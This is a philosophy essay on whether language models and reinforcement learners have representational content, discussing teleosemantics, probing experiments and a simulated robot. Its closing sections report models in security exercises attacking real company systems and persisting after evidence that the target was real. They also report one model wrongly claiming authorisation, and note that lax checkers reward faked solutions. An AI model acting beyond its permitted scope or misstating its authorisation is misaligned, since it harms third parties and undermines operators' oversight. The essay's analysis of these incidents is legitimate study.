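Pretraining scores each prediction with a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Training favors changes to the weights that lower the average loss, whether or not the text is true.

In the rating stage, people pick the answer they prefer from two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) gives the reward model's loss as −ln σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are its scores for the preferred answer and the other answer, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13, and if it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. The language model then trains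 on the reward model's scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the answers it would have produced before. So this stage selects for answers that raters would probably like, and for truth only as far as raters recognise and reward it, with a bias towards answers that earlier training had made likely.

Training a model on checked answers ties it more closely to the facts. Whether a program passes its test does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. But the answer to a geography question is checked against an answer key, which is itself a text that someone wrote.

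Millière and Buckner warn against the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model can do nothing but predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. They are right about abilities, since a model trained on prediction may also be able to translate or do mathematics. But the training objective still matters in teleosemantics, where the history of selection partly determines a state's content.

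### A city and the words about it

Suppose that a vector W occurs in a model whenever the text is about Warsaw. W carries information about the city, because most people who write about Warsaw have been there or have read someone who has. It also carries information about words, since "Poland" and "Vistula" are more likely than usual to come next. W has a causal history like that of the frog's neural state: Warsaw is the capital of Poland, people write that it is, W helps the model predict what they wrote, and the training algorithm keeps the weights that produce W.

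The distal content problem arises again here, with text in place of light. Every link in the causal chain from the city to W helps explain why W exists, but the network has no contact with the city comparable to the frog's swallowing the fly. In pretraining, the later layers of the network, which respond to W, succeeded whenever the words they had made probable came next. Millikan's method therefore gives W a content about words. Neander's theory seems to give the same result. The city helps cause W through the people who wrote about it, but for W to represent the city, her theory requires that responding to the text be a means of responding to the city. In pretraining, tracking the city was at best a means of tracking the text.

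Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the islanders itself. It may use the signal for "coconut" perfectly, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with one.

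In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it. They learned about it from others, who may also have learned about it from others. A language model is another link in such a chain, so its states can carry information about things it has never been in contact with. This seems a good answer to the octopus argument, but it only explains how a state could carry information about uranium. It doesn't show that training selected any state for carrying that information rather than information about the word "uranium".

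Training on sensory recordings wouldn't settle the matter either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its states would link words to sights and movements in great detail, but it would have learned only to continue a recording, as a language model learns to continue a text.

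### Later training as a source of functions

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Coelho Mollo and Millière had earlier called next-token prediction a model's proximate function. They argued that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, and that some of these involve the world.

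Their main example is the rating stage. Companies instruct raters to favour truthful answers, so training rewards the model when its answers match the facts. An inner state that helps the model do this survives training because of the information it carries about the facts. If the finished model outputs a falsehood, it fails at one of its functions, and so it misrepresents. The model needn't be right very often for this to hold, just as a beaver's tail splash can signal danger even if most splashes are false alarms.

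Raters reward answers they believe, so preferring a falsehood changes a model's weights as much as preferring a truth would. It is as if the pellets that a frog snaps at in place of flies were nourishing. The history of ratings therefore supports attributing to the model the function of producing what raters believe at least as well as the function of producing truths. Training on checked answers gives better support for the function of producing truths, at least for programs and sums, because a wrong answer gets no reward however convincing it looks.

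W formed during pretraining, and perhaps no rater ever asked about Warsaw, so one could also ask how the rating stage could give W a function. In their summary of the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière require only that states persist through the further training because they carry information that matters to success. If the model has a general mechanism for retrieving facts about cities, and training kept it because it gave true answers about Paris and Lima, then the model's states for Warsaw could share that function. A bee's dance for a place no bee has danced about before gets its content in much the same way. Experiments can test whether models have such general mechanisms.

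The raters also resemble Fodor's teacher, whose corrections could determine a child's concepts only because the teacher already had concepts. That would make the argument circular as an account of where all content comes from, but not as an account of how a model gets content from people who already have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend on people in this way, but deny that this makes the models' content merely a matter of interpretation. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that only a link to things in the world would solve the grounding problem, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

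Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining alone. They think it might be enough in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games. They add that if models have contents, these may not match human concepts, because very different pressures shaped the two. W might then mean something people have no term for, rather than the city or the word.

### Information that is there and information that is used

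In the best-known experiment on this question, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model around 2022 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) reports that the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

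As with decoding from brains, the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. The model's activity might only store the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello during its own training to compute the board from that list. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers altered the activity for one square so that the probe read white instead of black. The model then tended to produce moves that were legal on the altered board, which is strong evidence that its moves depend on an internal record of the board.

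In 2025 *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* extended the work to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using a method that needs no labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the first result was an artefact of the probe, though such accuracy measures only what information the models' states contain. In the same year Chen, Yuan and colleagues, in *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, trained a model on pictures of the board as well as moves. It played better than a model trained on moves alone, and its internal states were more robust to irrelevant changes in the input. Pictures can therefore improve a representation, even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a model can have one without them.

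Othello is an unusually favourable case because the rules that make a move legal also determine which moves appear in the records. A model that predicts the records therefore has to track the game, and being right about the text is almost the same as being right about the board. If a computer generated the training games, there may never have been a physical board. People can write false things about cities, however, so predicting text about a city correctly is not the same as being right about the city.

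A second set of experiments concerns grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner report that in 2022 Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity, and that the model then made verbs agree with their subjects less reliably. Researchers have since traced some of the circuits responsible for agreement, and a 2025 study found that models trained only on text in which the verb comes right after its subject can still get the verb right when many words separate the two.

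The state here is fairly clearly about grammatical number. "The scissors are on the table" takes a plural verb even if there is one pair of scissors, so the model's success depends on the noun's grammatical number and not on how many things there are. It shouldn't be a problem that this content is linguistic. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that a network may contain several kinds of representation, and it would be surprising if they were all about the same sort of thing.

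In the third experiment, Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) gave models a prompt that paired France with Paris and then asked for the capital of Poland. They found that certain layers add a vector to the model's activity that changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". They extracted this vector and added it while the model was processing other countries. With China it tended to produce "Beijing", and with Somalia "Mogadishu". In some cases the right city only moved up the model's ranking of possible outputs, and in 37% of cases nothing happened, so the mechanism must be more complicated than simple addition. Still, the model evidently uses a relation either between countries and capitals or between their names. The result fits both descriptions, because "Beijing" is both the true answer and the most likely word.

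### Maps inside the model

The finding about countries and capitals is one of several like it. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors that three language models produced for colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to have similar vectors, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in models' activity along which events are ordered by date and places by location. These findings could be read as evidence that the models have maps of colour, time and space.

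Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains why a correspondence between a model's word vectors and colours doesn't by itself show that the vectors represent colours. Such correspondences are easy to find, as they were for place cells. Words for similar colours also appear in similar sentences, so the vectors might match the statistics of colour words, and match the colours only because the statistics do, just as a copy of a map of Paris resembles Paris because the original map does.

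On Williams's account, a correspondence can give a state its content only if two further conditions hold. Later processing must respond to the relations between the inner states, and the model's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing they supposedly represent. Merullo's experiment is evidence that the first condition holds. Whether the second holds depends on what counts as success, and Williams, following Shea, determines this from the processes that stabilised the model's behaviour. Pretraining stabilised the production of probable words and later training stabilised something else, so the same inner map could be about different things depending on which stage of training explains it. Williams concludes that a model trained on text could plausibly represent the world, but that this is not yet established.

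The same reasoning applies to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that large models trained on different data come to arrange their inner states similarly because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. As evidence, inputs that produce similar states in one model increasingly tend to produce similar states in another. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that such similarity can't fix content, for the reason Fodor gave about causes and correlations. Even if two models' states were arranged identically, both models could be tracking words rather than the world. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that chance matches become more common as models grow. Once Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some local ones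 remained. Landau and Keren recommend studying what particular states do in particular tasks, as the experiments on Othello and capitals tried to do.

### Whether a model represents anything

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions for representation from rival theories and argue that language models meet all of them. On their account, a model's inner states carry information, help cause what the model does, take part in reasoning of a familiar kind, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and come from a process of selection. This is an effective reply to the view that a model is just a huge table of memorised phrases. But a state that was only about text could meet most of the same conditions, so the argument is better evidence that models have representations than of what those representations are about.

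In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that representations drive some of what models do, but takes no position on whether they represent text or the wider world. His account also doesn't require representations to lead to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. However, people made that map to show a place, as they did Machery's buried map. If an animal had always used an inner state in a way that got it lost, it's hard to see what would make that state a map of anywhere.

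*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) raises a more basic objection. A theory of content may explain what a state represents without explaining how a physical system comes to have representations in the first place. Wu argues that the main theories, including teleosemantics, at some step use concepts that apply only to systems that already represent. This problem matters for language models because they perform so well, yet it is unclear whether they represent anything.

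The objection seems weaker against the simplest cases. One can describe frogs, flies, tongues and differences in breeding without mentioning content, and then ask whether the frog's signal meets Millikan's definition. Wu would probably answer that the definition is too permissive. He is looking for a state whose failure counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, and not only for an observer. The frog's signal may not meet that standard, while the states of Buckner's monkey, which adjusts after biting a wax apple, are better candidates. A language model's prediction errors change its weights during training, but an ordinary false answer after training does not, so a model that met the standard while it was learning might no longer meet it when people use it.

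### Words with a public meaning

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a language model's sentences can be meaningful even if nothing inside the model has mental content. The model's words come from an existing language, whereas an ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand hasn't used those words. On Millikan's theory, people keep copying a word because its past uses were useful to speakers and hearers, and a model's output continues that line of copies. Grindrod also argues from Gareth Evans's theory of names that a model can use a name, although it can't take the role of the people who know the name's bearer and keep the practice of using the name going.

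On the opposing side, *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* points out that the same expression can mean different things on different occasions. It argues that the speaker's intention determines which meaning applies, and that models have no intentions that could do this. For example, "bank" has two meanings in the public language, which doesn't determine which one applies in "She waited by the bank". The rest of the text usually does, however, and models give "bank" different vectors in texts about rivers and texts about money. If nothing else determines the meaning, whether the model's sentence has one may depend on whether those vectors are about anything, so Grindrod's approach can't always avoid that harder question.

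Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look outside the network for what gives its outputs meaning. They imagine a bank that assesses a customer, Lucie, with a neural network called SmartCredit, which takes in about 100,000 numbers and outputs 550, a very poor score. Lucie wants to know what makes 550 a measure of her creditworthiness, and she can't find out by inspecting the calculations. Cappelen and Dever think that existing theories, on which meaning depends on a speaker's history and surroundings, are broadly right but too closely modelled on people. They therefore state those theories more abstractly, so that a network's training history can play the part that learning a word plays for a person. They use a theory based on functions to explain what makes an output a claim about someone and not just a number.

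The SmartCredit example raises the same problem as the frog, and the answer could affect whether Lucie gets a house. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases to reproduce the score that a human assessor had given each customer. Suppose the assessors marked down everyone from Lucie's neighbourhood, whether or not they repaid their loans. If SmartCredit's function is to reproduce the assessors' scores, her score of 550 may be correct, but if its function is to measure risk, that score may be badly wrong. The bank's reasons for installing SmartCredit suggest that its function is to measure risk, but its training data suggest that it is to reproduce the assessors' scores.

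In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant gives an assessor-type answer for language models. He holds that a model represents a class of appropriate texts rather than directly representing the world, and that its makers define this class by their choices in building the model.

### A likely falsehood

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads, and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that hasn't been retrained still outputs "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. The answer is now false, but it is still the most likely word. On these views, whether the model has made a mistake depends on its function.

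| Candidate function | Is "Warsaw" a mistake? | What would be a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what people write | No | "Kraków", while most people still write "Warsaw" |
| Produce what raters prefer | Not until the raters hear the news | An answer they would mark down |
| Match an answer key | Not until someone corrects the key | Any answer that isn't in the key |
| State what is true | Yes, from the day of the move | Any false answer |

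The first row is counterintuitive because pretraining can push a model that has the capital right towards getting it wrong. Suppose pretraining resumes after the move, and 95 of every 100 new texts that name the capital still give it as Warsaw. A model that gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and "Kraków" 0.05 has an average loss of (0.95 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 3.00), or about 0.20. With the two probabilities swapped, the average loss is about 2.85. If W's only function comes from prediction, then no inner state has misrepresented Poland, because no state had the function of representing Poland correctly.

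In the last row, the model begins to misrepresent without any change inside it, as Dennett's coin machine does when it arrives in Panama. A defender might say that the state means "Warsaw was the capital when training ended", which is still true. That content would make sense for a state that nobody uses any more, but people ask the model about the present. If Grindrod is right about public language, the sentence on the screen is false in every row. Arai and Tsugawa, who favour a consensus theory of truth for language models, might not call even the sentence false until people's usage had changed.

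The model's answer can also conflict with its inner states. Suppose the resumed training includes the five texts that report the move, and some state in the model comes to track them, while the output still follows the majority. On the last row, that state could be correct and the answer wrong. An experimenter could look for the state with a probe and then strengthen it. If the model then began to place the parliament and the president's office in Kraków as well, the state would be affecting more than the probability of one word.

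## Artificial agents that act, and the question of understanding

In pretraining, a language model's outputs don't affect what it receives next, because its inputs come from an existing collection of text. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by the results of its actions, each output helps determine the next input. The feedback is also different. As Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, it includes a number, the reward, which doesn't specify the correct output. An action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to reward later.

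### A robot and a door

A hypothetical simulated robot begins each run in a hall. It can plug into a weak socket there, which earns 1 unit of reward and ends the run, or it can drive toward a doorway. If the door is open, the robot enters a second room, which earns nothing, and can then plug into a charging dock, which earns 10. If the door is shut, the run ends with no reward. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate how much reward will follow from each action, and the robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

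Q-learning, a standard method, changes each estimate in proportion to the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimate for the action just taken, *R* is the reward it earned, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, each update corrects half of the error, and all estimates start at 0. On the first run, the robot happens to go through the open door and use the dock. The estimate for the dock rises to 5, but the estimate for the doorway stays at 0, because the dock's estimate was still 0 when the robot entered the second room. On the second run, the error for the doorway is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for the socket cannot exceed 1, so the robot now prefers an open doorway. With practice, the doorway's estimate approaches 9.

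Suppose training has also given the network an inner state, D, that occurs when the image shows an open door. D's producer is the part of the network that processes the image. Its consumer is the motors together with the part of the network that turns D into estimates. If a picture of an open door hangs on the wall and sets off D, the robot drives into the wall and gets nothing. On a consumer-based theory, D is then false, since training kept the link from D to driving only because of the runs in which there was a way through.

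The estimate of 9 is also wrong in this case, but it could be wrong even when D is right. If someone has removed the dock, D correctly signals an open door, but the estimate is far too high. Or perhaps D means "dock this way", since the robot has never used a door for anything else. As with the pigeon, a second use for doors would help to distinguish the two contents.

When the robot hits the wall, the learning algorithm computes an error of 0 − 9 = −9 and lowers the estimate. The mistake therefore has an effect inside the system, much as Buckner's theory of error-correcting learning requires, at least while learning is switched on.

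Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, argue that such states should be judged by how much reward they bring, not by their accuracy. They are answering Hutto and Myin, who think a person can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. Rusanen and colleagues reply that Hutto and Myin have the wrong kind of representation in mind, one that describes how things are, whereas a system choosing between movements needs states that stand in for the expected outcomes of its actions. This is a good reply, but the contrast between reward and accuracy seems too sharp. The robot earns its 10 units only if there is a way through, so reward favours accuracy, but only about the features of doors that affect reward.

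They also point out that "environment" in this field means the formal set of situations the algorithm interacts with. The door that D is about is part of a computer program. If engineers copied the network into a physical robot, D would be in much the same position as the state of Dennett's coin machine when the machine first arrived in Panama.

### Functions and goals

Butlin mainly asks what makes a system an agent. He compares reinforcement learners with AlexNet, an influential 2012 program that learned from correctly labelled images to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet may correlate with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the link from that pattern to the output "panda" because of this correlation. This meets Dretske's conditions for behaviour governed by thought, so AlexNet is an agent on his theory. Butlin concludes that these conditions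 are too weak, because AlexNet, like a heart, performs a function without pursuing any goal.

Butlin's remedy is to require that the learning be sensitive to what outputs lead to. The robot learned to take the doorway because it gave access to the dock, whereas AlexNet's answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Both kinds of learning can give functions to parts of a system, but according to Butlin, only learning that uses information about where outputs lead, and that promotes reward over a series of actions, gives a system a goal. The goal belongs to the whole system, because the whole system acts. The system keeps its goal after engineers stop the learning, because its actions still have the same explanation.

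One of Butlin's cases bears on representation, though he says his paper is not about it. Engineers could record what the trained robot does in every situation and train a second network to match the records. The copy would drive through the same doors. On Butlin's account it would have no goal, because its training was sensitive only to agreement with the records. If the copy has a state that occurs at open doors, training kept that state because it helped predict what the first robot does, so the state may be about the records rather than doors. A language model that has only been pretrained is like the copy, except that it learned to predict human writing instead of a robot's behavior. Butlin denies that such models are agents.

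Butlin accepts that a difference in history can matter even if the two robots behave identically, just as he accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. The difference would also affect behaviour if someone moved the dock and both systems went on learning in their original ways. The first robot would come to follow the dock, while the copy would go on matching the old records.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give a stricter definition of agency, which requires action to be grounded in beliefs and desires and coherent with a model of the world. A theory of content can't start from that definition, because beliefs and desires already have content.

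### Language models with tools

Companies now connect language models to browsers, programming tools and other software. Such a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, and the result of each action becomes part of its next input. If developers trained it by scoring whole series of actions on their results, it seems to meet Butlin's requirement for having a goal.

Acting also widens what the model's states can mean. Suppose a state occurs whenever a text mentions a certain file. A model that only continues text can succeed whether or not the file exists, as long as people would write as if it did. An agent that tries to open the file gets an error message if it isn't there, and may fail at its task. Because the file's existence now affects which actions succeed, training can give a state the function of tracking it. Similarly, an agent that books a train to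 Warsaw succeeds only if the traveller can get to the city. The agent's inputs are still text, just as the frog's are light, but in both cases success depends on something beyond the input.

This widening has limits. If a company adds a tool after training, the model can immediately do more, but on theories that base content on past success, its states do not yet have new contents. Training also favours only the distinctions that affect reward. If the program that checks an agent's work accepts a fake solution, training rewards faking a solution as much as finding one. If the agent trains in artificial environments that reward the same actions whether or not a system looks real, training gives none of its states the function of distinguishing real systems from simulated ones.

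### Acting on a false view of the situation

In 2026, several models with tools attacked real systems during security exercises. Their task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first reported three such incidents in July and thought the models had probably mistaken the real systems for part of the simulation. In September, in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own situation.

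For the September assessment, researchers replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence and counted how often a model still took the harmful step. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had written that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In unaltered replays, it accessed the company's system about 69% of the time. When researchers added a record showing that the company was long established, the rate was still about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and a more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. If a false representation explains what this model did, its content was closer to the access being allowed than to the company being unreal.

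An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack much later, after recognising a real company's name. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time, and never when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped 100% of the time.

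Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays whichever evidence it had. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from taking its original route, and in 22% of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

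The notice and the operator's note had similar effects on Opus 4.7, though they differed in wording and position, while the business record had almost none. A description in terms of content explains this by grouping the two effective messages together, since both concerned permission. It also predicts that a third message about permission, worded differently, would work as well. This is a good reason to prefer it to a list of each input and the probability of each action, which could describe the same behavior without mentioning content but would not explain the pattern.

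Misrepresentation explains much less about Mythos 5's behavior, because the evidence changed what the model wrote about reality far more than what the model did. Part of the explanation for its behavior seems to be momentum. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model at once in 90% of replays if it was the latest item in the record, but in only 40% if three of the model's turns came after it. The reminder's content was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

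These experiments altered text, whose meaning in English doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, so Egan could still call the talk of misrepresentation a useful gloss. Researchers at Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5 and found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning described the environment as simulated. They regard this as inconclusive because their tools can give false readings. They also searched the training data for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. A teleosemanticist would need that history to show that some inner state had the function of tracking reality or permission.

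### Content, meaning to the system, and understanding

The robot's states can have content without meaning anything to the robot, and even if they do mean something to it, it may not understand doors. AlexNet illustrates the first possibility. Its panda pattern has a producer, a consumer and a history of selection, so it has content on many teleosemantic theories. But a wrong label matters only to the people who use AlexNet, and it would be odd to say that the pattern means anything to AlexNet itself.

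On one view, a state can mean something only to a body that has to keep itself alive. A frog that catches nothing but inedible pellets starves, whereas a robot that drives into walls only loses points. An engineer could change the sign of the reward and get a robot that seeks out walls just as readily, so the robot's errors are failures by someone else's standard. An experimenter also decides which of a pigeon's pecks earn grain, but the pigeon needs food to survive.

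Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, considers a similar view about experiences that feel good or bad. He replies that animals have such experiences about events, such as reproduction, that do nothing to maintain their own bodies. The same point applies to meaning, since the sight of a mate presumably means something to a Pacific salmon, which dies soon after spawning. A defender of the view could count reproduction as a stake too, but then it is less clear why a trained goal shouldn't count. Butlin adds that conscious experience depends on internal processes, which a non-living system could copy. A teleosemanticist can't defend meaning in machines this way, because on teleosemantics content depends on history as well.

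The rival view is that a trained goal is enough for a state to mean something to the system that has it. Butlin's account of goals suggests how this might work, although he offers it as an account of agency. On this view, D means something to the robot because the robot as a whole acts to reach the dock and fails when D is false. AlexNet has no such goal, so the view implies, as expected, that AlexNet's states mean nothing to it.

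Having a trained goal can involve very little, however. In simple forms of training, as Butlin notes, the reward changes a network's weights after it has acted but doesn't affect how it processes the input. The robot may therefore have no state that stands for reward. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, is a better candidate for having one, because it evaluates possible future positions and uses the results to choose its moves. A trained goal is enough for a state to mean something to the system if this requires only that the system's own success depends on the state, but the goal alone doesn't settle the matter if the system must be able to be better or worse off.

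Teleosemantics can be used to identify which of the robot's responses are errors and which distinctions it uses. The picture on the wall produces an error, and the colour of the door makes no difference to anything the robot does. Whether the robot can reason about doors is a separate question. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase. If a robot using Q-learning finds that the dock has gone, it lowers its estimate for the dock but heads for the doorway again on the next run, because the doorway's estimate hasn't changed yet. A robot with a table of where each action leads could work out in the hall that the doorway no longer leads to a reward. This inference is simple, though, and hardly anyone would say that having such a table amounts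 to understanding doors.

A theory of concepts would have to explain what else the robot needs in order to recognise a door as a door. Goldstein and Levinstein add that beliefs and desires require both representations and stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. Consciousness is a separate question, since the frog's signal can be wrong whether or not the frog feels anything, and the same is true of D.

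Opus 4.7's answers about permission show how content and understanding can differ. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. It could draw the right conclusion when a question prompted it to, but had not done so while acting. Teleosemantics might explain why the "yes" answers were errors. Whether the model understood what permission is depends on how reliably someone has to make such connections to count as understanding, and people also fail to apply principles they would accept if asked.
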